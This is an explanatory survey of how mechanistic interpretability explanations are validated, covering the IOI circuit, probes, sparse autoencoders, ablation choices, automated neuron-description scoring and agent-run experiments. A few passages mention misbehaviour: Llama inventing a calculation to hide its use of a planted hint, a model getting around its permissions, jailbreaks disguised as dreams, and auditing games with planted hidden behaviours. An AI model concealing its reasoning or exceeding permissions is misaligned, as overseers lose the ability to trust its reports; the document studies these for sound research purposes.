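# Validating mechanistic explanations of AI models: counterfactual prediction, ablation, known test models, and use for detection and steering

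## What a mechanistic explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which parts produce a particular behaviour and what each part computes. People design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, so there is no blueprint to check an explanation against. Researchers therefore test explanations by experiment. They predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs, disable the parts that the explanation names, try their methods on models whose mechanism they already know, and use their findings to detect harmful content or to change what the model does.

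### The parts of a language model

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the text in a stack of layers. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training.

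At each token position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

h_0 represents the input tokens, and the other terms are what the two kinds of component in each layer have added so far. Because the model sums these contributions, an experimenter can remove or replace one and then run the rest of the model.

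The Attn terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns attention weights to that position and the earlier ones, then writes a weighted sum of their transformed information to the current position. The MLP terms come from multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position separately. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to some explanation, carries out one task.

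Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for meaningful directions in the space of activations. They have three common tools for this:

- A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label that people have chosen, such as "harmful".
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes z = σ(xW + b), where x is the activation and z, a much longer list, holds the latents. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the latents as linear probes that come without labels, and people or other language models have to supply the labels later.
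- A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to activations, or subtracts from them, to change behaviour.

### Indirect object identification

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Finding this name is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit for this task that has since become a standard test case.

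The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. In every test sentence somebody gives something to somebody, so a sentence about buying flowers for Mary is already slightly outside the tested set.

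Three steps are enough to solve the task: find all the names so far (John, Mary, John), drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that groups of attention heads carry out these steps. In the flower sentence, duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first one and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last token, where they use this record to turn the attention of the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

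The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some classes fit the three steps less neatly. Negative name movers lower the right answer's score, and backup name movers take over when an experimenter disables the regular ones. The circuit includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, which is the figure Wang and colleagues give. They left the MLPs running throughout, and the model fails the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The claim is about how names move between positions while the rest of the model is running.

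### Four claims that sound alike

Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of the name movers. Saying that it "handles the name" could mean that its activations carry information about the name, that changing them can change the output, that the model uses them on these inputs, or that the head computes some stated function. Each claim needs its own evidence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Observations support claims about correlation, interventions support claims about their own effects, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case need still more evidence.

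A probe can establish that a part of a model carries information. It has to predict the label on examples it was not trained on and beat a control probe trained on random labels, since a flexible classifier can fit noise. Success does not show that the model uses the information. Components keep adding to the residual stream, so a trace of early processing can survive through many layers that never use it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a chat model declines a request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but the layer need not compute it. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that the probe cannot express.

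An experimenter has to intervene to show that a part can change the output. With a steering vector v, the experimenter replaces the activation h with h + αv and checks whether the output shifts as the strength α grows. Joshi and colleagues call a vector that passes this test a "control handle". Such a vector may mix several concepts, and it may work by a route that the model does not normally take. For example, if an experimenter adds the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" to the last layer of GPT-2, the model will tend to say "Mary" after almost any text, including texts that mention nobody. This effect does not explain the model's output on the flower sentence.

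To test the third claim, that the model uses a part on these inputs, the experimenter starts from an ordinary input, removes what the part contributes, and looks for a change. Ablation does this by replacing an activation with an uninformative value. Resample ablation, also called activation patching, takes the replacement from a different input. Wang and colleagues ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Doing this to head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, and few other heads had a large effect. A drop like this is evidence that the model uses the head, but the absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another part may stand in for the missing one.

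These results are averages over many sentences. Saying that GPT-2 would not have answered "Mary" to the flower sentence without head 9.9 is a stronger claim. As Joshi and colleagues point out, such a claim needs a model that specifies what stays fixed. In a transformer, the experimenter can either let later heads change in response to the removal or hold them at their original values, and the answer may depend on this choice.

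The choice of inputs matters just as much. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, according to which of the two people is named first. Head 9.9 takes part in both, but very different signals direct its attention. When the indirect object comes second, as Mary does in the flower sentence, earlier heads mark the name as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 attends to the name with that mark. When the indirect object comes first, this cue is useless and the model relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them only suggestive, but the clusters do not depend on them. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits grouped by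 the wording of the sentence instead. The phrase "the circuit for IOI" is therefore less precise than it seemed in 2022, and an explanation should state which sentences it covers.

The fourth claim is about function, for instance that head 9.9 copies whatever name it attends to. Ablation alone cannot establish this, because ablating a head that always promoted the second name in the sentence, or one that only lowered the score of "John", would also cause a drop on the flower sentence. Distinguishing these functions requires a test on which they would produce different results. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they tested whether the signal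 identifies the repeated name itself or its position, using altered sentences that reversed one signal but not the other. They found that both matter, but position matters more.

Interchange interventions generalize this kind of test. The experimenter swaps an internal state between runs on two inputs and checks whether the output changes as it should under the proposed algorithm. Suppose that some state records which name is repeated. Inserting that state from a run on "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for" into the run on the original sentence should change the model's answer to "John".

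The evidence for the functions assigned to heads varies even within the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues showed that the duplicate-token heads attend to earlier copies of a token in random text, but they did not have time to do the weight analysis that would show whether these heads really detect repetition. The label "name mover" is better supported than "duplicate-token head", but the finished circuit diagram doesn't show this difference.

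Published wording often blurs these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half can be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure measures how readers may interpret the wording, not how many findings are wrong. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers, including the IOI paper, and found that none had a section on the assumptions that connect its tests to its causal claim. The sample was hand-picked and had a single coder, so it is weak evidence of how common the omission is. For activation patching, such assumptions include that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the replacement does not activate normally inactive pathways, and that the measured score reflects the behaviour in question.

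### Descriptions as hypotheses

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide explaining a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. They stress that the descriptions are only hypotheses until validated, and regret that the field has often treated them as conclusions.

Their reasons concern how researchers arrive at descriptions. The simplest method is to collect the texts on which a component is most active and look for what they have in common. This shows a correlation between the texts and the activity, but not what causes the component to activate. It also makes it easy to see familiar concepts in a model that may use unfamiliar ones. Annotators have read very different meanings into the same direction in BERT, an older language model, depending on which collection of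 texts the examples came from. Arbitrarily chosen directions can also yield plausible descriptions, so plausibility is not evidence that a description is correct.

Sharkey and colleagues put a plain question in its place: does the hypothesis make good predictions about the network's behaviour? *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* spells out what a claim needs before it can fail such a test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure, and finds that many current explanations fall short. Sharkey and colleagues list six ways to validate a description:

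1. Predict activations and counterfactuals. From the description alone, a person or another model predicts how active the component will be on new inputs, or what will happen downstream after an ablation.
2. Predict and explain unusual failures. The IOI circuit depends on spotting the repeated name, so repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues therefore slipped an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 small now preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit.
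3. Rebuild a part by hand. Researchers working on an image network in 2020 replaced its curve detectors with simple handmade parts, on the strength of their account of how the originals worked.
4. Test on ground truth. If people wrote the weights of a small network themselves, they know its mechanism and can see whether an interpretability method recovers it.
5. Use the hypothesis for an engineering goal, such as editing a model to get a change in behaviour that the explanation predicts.
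6. Use it competitively. The explanation has to do the job at least as well as other methods, in a fair comparison on real tasks that nobody selected to flatter it. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in such comparisons.

These strategies do not all test the same claim. Rebuilding a part gives direct evidence about the function it computes. A ground-truth test checks the method, and its result has to hold for models that nobody wrote by hand. Engineering success is disputed as a standard, and it may require only the second of the four claims, because a steering vector can work well even if the explanation of why it works is false.

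## Turning an explanation into predictions and scoring them

A description such as "this head copies names" can be made to fit almost any result unless someone has said beforehand what would count against it. To make it testable, a researcher writes down which inputs it covers, which edit or intervention to make, what should change, and by how much. For head 9.9 in the IOI circuit, the researcher could test new sentences from the 15 templates and predict that the average logit gap between the two names will shrink by at least 1 when the head's direct contribution to the output is replaced with its contribution on a sentence about three unrelated people. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but the researcher has to choose it before running the test. If the gap shrinks by only 0.2, the prediction has failed, even if the sample is large enough to rule out noise.

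Vague wording also makes it impossible for an explanation to fail. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined GPT-4's explanations of individual neurons and found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of them. Another explanation reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A reader cannot tell whether the neuron should respond to a question mark, and could count either result as a success. Two lists, one of strings that should activate the neuron and one of strings that should not, remove the ambiguity.

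The test also has to check every part of the claim. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was studying a small model trained to flag spam words. The agent hypothesized that one component detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. It planned to replace the component's activations at the spam words, disable one neuron, and look for a drop in performance. But these interventions would cause the same drop if the component used only the current word, which is what it actually did.

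### Predicting activations

The easiest prediction to score on a large scale is when a neuron or latent will be active. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron was active, together with the activations, and wrote a short explanation. Then GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a set of texts. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted ones â:

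r = cov(a, â) / (σ_a σ_â)

A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of these explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

Even explanations with high scores were often wrong. Huang and colleagues tested the explanations of 300 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. When a sentence contained a word that fitted the explanation, the neuron was active 64% of the time, and the explanation covered only 50% of the words that activated the neuron. The original scoring method did not catch these errors because of how it chose test texts. It used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but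 it will probably get a perfect score because random texts rarely contain "2001". A fair test has to include texts for which a wrong explanation would make wrong predictions.

Later scores use more texts on which the component is inactive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two scores that are now common for SAE latents. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it receives texts with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description. Researchers use these scores to compare SAEs, but work from 2026 gives several reasons for caution.

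One problem is that the scores depend heavily on arbitrary choices. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random sample drawn from it, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the phrasing. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did, on both models and all four metrics they tested. For the original correlation score on Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but on three of the four metrics, the ten highest-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another no more than expected by chance. This matters when researchers use the scores to pick latents for further study.

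A scorer may also do well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. For 500 latents of GPT-2 small, the texts that activate the latent had 1.9 marked tokens on average and the inactive texts had 3.6, because the software places the marks differently in each. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number in the inactive texts, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts) of 0.969. The language models that read the description reached 0.838. On another 500 latents, a similar rule that was not given that number scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844. A score of 0.84 is therefore not much evidence for a description, since a rule that ignores the description does better. Chen found no sign that the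 language models counted marks, and does not claim that published rankings of SAEs are wrong.

Chen therefore recommends publishing each score next to that of the best rule that ignores the description, and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled between latents. On ordinary passages without the telltale cues, one scorer's average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. That difference comes from the descriptions, but it doesn't show whether the latents are meaningful. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that SAEs whose directions are frozen at random values come close to trained SAEs on several automated scores.

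None of these scores measures how an activation affects the model's later computation, a more basic limitation that OpenAI pointed out in 2023. A neuron that is active on every full stop might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Its activations would be the same in both cases, so even predicting them perfectly would not show which function it has.

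### Predicting the effect of an intervention

To test the downstream part of an explanation, an experimenter changes the activation and checks the output. Huang and colleagues did this with interchange interventions. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations tied them to a concept and swapped the top-ranked ones. Except on numbers, this worked about as well as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Swapping neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens worked much better. Swapping a single neuron never produced the predicted change, so part of the problem may be that a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons.

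For SAE latents, Paulo and colleagues turned the idea into a score. The experimenter generates some text normally and some while changing the latent, and a scoring model calculates how probable the description z is in the light of each:

S = E[log p(z | text with the intervention)] − E[log p(z | ordinary text)]

A high S means the altered text makes the description much more likely. The strength of the intervention must be the same in every comparison, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the same few words, which is easy to describe. The score identifies descriptions for latents that activation-based scores miss. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

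Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether descriptions predict both what activates a component and how it affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model used each description to write five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. For the output test, a judge received the description and three sets of text, one generated while amplifying the component and two while amplifying random others, and picked the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on activating texts usually scored higher than output-based descriptions on the input test and lower on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining both kinds of description worked best overall. For example, one feature was active on sentences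 about business competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war". Neither fact alone would suggest this role.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measured the input and output scores of latents in two Gemma 2 models and found high input scores in early layers and high output scores in later ones. A researcher who selects latents by their activating texts will therefore tend to pick ones with little direct effect on the next word.

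Amplifying a latent after a neutral prompt such as "I think" shows what effects the latent can have, but these may differ from its effects on the inputs that normally activate it. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore intervenes only in contexts where the latent is already active.

A mathematical argument explains why activation data cannot replace such experiments. Ordinary texts reveal how the output varies only along the directions in which the activations happen to vary. An intervention can push the activations in some other direction, and the data are then compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove this for a broad class of functions. With access to the model's weights, a researcher can calculate the missing information as a gradient, the rate at which the output F changes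 with the activation H. For an edit Δ, the predicted average effect is:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

The formula is exact only for very small edits, so Guo and colleagues compared its predictions with real ablations of single latents in four model-SAE pairs. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. One possible reason for the probe's low accuracy is that a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens.

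In an example that the researchers picked afterwards, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed that probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

### Predicting behaviour on edited prompts

An explanation can also concern a whole behaviour, such as why a model made a particular mistake. Here the natural test is to edit the prompt. Counterfactual simulatability, a measure that Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on edited inputs. For a long time, researchers could test it only in narrow settings, mostly by planting a hint in the prompt and then removing it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August,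 built a pipeline that finds suitable cases in ordinary conversations. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) has four steps:

1. Sample. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. For the evaluation there were 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed for the rest of the investigation.
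3. Investigate. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for every response.
4. Verify. A judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The evaluation keeps investigations that score at least 8.

One investigation concerned the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2) the results run from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The explanation is that the names "max" and "min" mislead the model about what the function does.

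In other experiments, renaming only "max" or only "min" led the model to the right answer more than 80% of the time, so the error depends on having both names. With "upper" and "lower" instead, the model was wrong 57% of the time. The agent also ruled out the surrounding code as the cause, because the error rate was 93% with the function on its own. It was less careful with the hypothesis that the model notices the bug but avoids mentioning it. The agent recorded this as refuted, even though asking the model to look for bugs reduced the error rate from about 87% to 43%.

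Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured results as correct answers. Each investigation supplies up to four claims in a fixed format: the behaviour, its original rate, the edit, and a prediction that the edit will change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They discard cases in between. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference can reach about 13 points, so the wide gap between the thresholds prevents most labelling errors from sampling noise. The false claims are not easy to spot, because each comes from a hypothesis that the agent thought worth testing.

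Three further filters remove claims with a vague mechanism, edits whose effect another agent could not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma-3-27B, these filters reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

### Whether reading activations helps

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. The baseline predictor had only this transcript. Others could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations:

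- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The predictor chooses a part of the transcript and asks a question about it.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of the activation at a token. The predictor can select up to 32 tokens per call.
- A sparse autoencoder returns the 15 most active latents at each selected token, with their descriptions.

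None of the tools helped. The measure here is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results on the Gemma-3-27B claims:

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
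| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning, and for the unfiltered set of Gemma claims. Allowing 2 or 10 tool calls instead of 5, or 16 or 64 tokens per call instead of 32, changed the difference from the baseline only slightly, to between −0.012 and +0.004. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

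The tools did influence the predictors, which reversed their yes-or-no answers on 8–16% of claims when given them. Most reversals were to "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case, Gemma had to look up goals on the streaming site Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for a different tool, and changing that default stopped Gemma from choosing it. The predictor that read only the transcript identified this link, but the autoencoder's descriptions, which were about examples of famous streamers, led the other predictor to conclude that the default did not matter.

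Outputs like these usually mention both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching every token of the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the baseline's predictions improved AUROC by only 0.001, since most of what they contained was already visible in the transcript.

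Three features of the test limit how far this result extends. First, the tools could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because an agent that could edit prompts or activations could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. They chose these three tools because they had worked in earlier auditing studies, and did not test any that analyse weights or circuits, although they suggest that finding causes may require such access. Second, the behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Third, the explanations concern behaviour, so CHIVE can't confirm or refute a claim about a circuit. For example, "misled by the parameter names" doesn't identify which parts of Gemma are misled or how. CHIVE measures whether reading activations helps somebody find the cause of a behaviour when the transcript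 is already available.

The same kinds of tools did help in auditing games, where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into the model. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because planted behaviour shows up in the activations as something absent from the prompt, such as a secret word. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually one part of the prompt among many.

CHIVE does not test how well such tools suggest hypotheses, which is where supporters often say the tools' value lies. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are few, but they suggest that choosing between hypotheses is harder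 than coming up with them.

Anthropic uses the same tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, to support claims about a model's reasoning, such as the claim that it regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it not regarded the action as legitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They write that causal claims based on tool outputs "should only be treated as suggestive evidence", and note that most case studies in system cards do not compare the results with those of someone who read only the transcript.

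### Training models to predict behaviour

The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims, respectively, about their own behaviour. Each model saw its own transcript and one claim, and learned to answer yes or no. Both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts, on investigations held out from training. They also did so on prompts from PETRI, an automated safety testing tool whose conversations look very different from those in WildChat.

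The skill also carried over to planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, users asked who was at fault in a personal dispute and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that its answer would change without the opinion. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model ranked cases better after training, but it still predicted a change so rarely that it identified only 11% of the cases where one occurred.

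These gains do not seem to come from introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about one of them, the other model predicted its behaviour just as well. The ability to answer yes or no also did not reliably lead to good explanations. They trained the models to explain the causes of their behaviour in writing, then gave these explanations to other models judging the claims. Weak models did better with the explanations, but strong ones did worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

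A different approach is to train the interpretability tool itself to make predictions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, December 2025) does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reduces the model's activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder, a modified copy of Llama, receives only these concepts and a question about the model's behaviour. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to pass on information that is useful for many purposes. The two parts first learn together to predict how ordinary web texts continue. The encoder then stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user.

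The decoder revealed information that Llama's own answers left out. In one test, the prompt gave Llama the answer to a question about a large prime number and called it a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation, whereas the decoder often mentioned the hint. In another test, prompts that disguised harmful requests as dreams led Llama to give dangerous instructions. The decoder identified the harmful request 50% of the time using only the activations on the prompt, compared with less than 30% for every other method.

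Some of the best results, however, came from removing the 16-concept limit and giving the decoder the full activations. This version was the best at revealing the hint, and it more than tripled the success rate on one of the other jailbreaks. But the limit makes an answer checkable, because a person can see which concepts the answer rests on. More training narrowed the gap on several tasks, although concept quality began to level off at around 100 million tokens of training text.

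The decoder attributed about half of Llama's refusals of harmful requests to concern about legal liability. A concept described as covering legal and formal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases, but the same description also mentions full stops and references to future events. This is weak evidence that Llama represents something legal, and no evidence that this representation causes the refusals.

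When Llama wrongly said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had already suppressed neurons related to dates and found that the mistake disappeared. That intervention is the only reason the second explanation is much better supported than the first.

The decoder's tests are also easier than CHIVE's in one respect, because they cover what the model is doing with its current prompt, whereas CHIVE's require predicting what it would do with a different one. Nobody has yet published a direct comparison.

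### Agents that explain circuits

Stating a prediction, testing it and revising the explanation takes a lot of work, some of which language model agents can now do. Khan and colleagues (June 2026) gave agents 84 small circuits with 163 components whose functions were known from the programs the circuits implement. Their system, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), works through one component at a time. It records observations, proposes a function, writes a validation plan and runs the test. The plan specifies the prediction, the procedure, the activations to change, and which results would support or refute the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails, the agent tries again, up to three times.

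With the best model for each measure, HyVE identified the general type of a component 79% of the time and the task of the whole circuit 83% of the time. Its detailed descriptions scored at most 0.59 out of 1. In a sample that people checked by hand, the hypotheses of the three leading models nearly always followed from their observations, but the models had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran without errors 93% of the time, but its plans more often missed part of the hypothesis. Removing the validation step reduced accuracy on the task by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

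Agents may not run causal tests unless the procedure requires them. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, using the same Claude model but no fixed procedure. It intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Yet it identified the task as often as HyVE did, 76.7% of the time. A correct description of the task therefore doesn't show that an agent has tested its explanation, so a reviewer needs to see the record of experiments.

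The harm from skipping or misreading such tests was clearer on a real model. Khan and colleagues applied HyVE to a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Some of these components carry signals that correlate with the answer but have little effect on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had led on the small circuits, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook a correlated signal for a cause of the answer.

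## Choosing and running an ablation

Researchers have to intervene on a model to tell causes from correlated signals, as in the addition circuit. Even to disable a single head, they must decide what to replace, with what value and at which positions, and the same circuit can pass a test under one set of decisions and fail under another. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) sorts these decisions into six choices and compares seven published studies, no two of which made the same six.

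### The six choices

| Choice | Options | Original test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, MLPs, neurons, SAE latents | Attention heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, resample | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Destroy the signal, or restore it | Destroy |
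| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Granularity sets a limit on what the test can show: ablating a whole layer cannot reveal which of its heads mattered.

A node is a component's whole output, so replacing the output of head 9.9 changes what every later component receives. An edge is a single connection, such as the one from head 9.9 to the final output, and replacing it changes what only one recipient receives. A path is a chain of edges from input to output. Path tests are the most specific, but they are often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit as its discoverers defined it, for example by ablating edges if they defined it as a set of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a large difference between node and edge ablation. In models with at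 least 410 million parameters, circuits kept 35–90% accuracy when zero ablation replaced whole outputs and at most 0.5% when it replaced individual edges.

Some circuits specify token positions as well as components. For example, the IOI circuit includes the S-inhibition heads only at the last token. A researcher can choose what to ablate at each position, or treat all positions alike.

The last two choices combine into four tests. Suppose the clean input is the flower sentence and the corrupted input is a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names.

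- Run the clean input and ablate the circuit. The preference for "Mary" should disappear.
- Run the corrupted input and restore the clean activations inside the circuit. The preference should come back.
- Run the clean input and ablate everything outside the circuit. The preference should survive.
- Run the corrupted input and restore the clean activations everywhere outside the circuit. The preference should stay absent.

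Restoring a circuit's clean activations and ablating every edge outside the circuit both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but ablation is the stricter test. With restoration, the clean signal can still reach the output through edges outside the circuit. Ablating those edges prevents this.

### Replacement values

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. This removes everything the component contributes, including any part that is the same on every input. The method is simple and needs no second set of inputs. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. If a head's output never comes near zero, ablating it gives later components a value unlike any they received in training.

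Noise ablation usually adds random numbers to the representations of the input tokens and uses the resulting activations. This obscures information without fully deleting it, because the original representations are still part of the sum. The method works on any task because it doesn't require a matching corrupted sentence, but it can push the model's activations far from their usual values.

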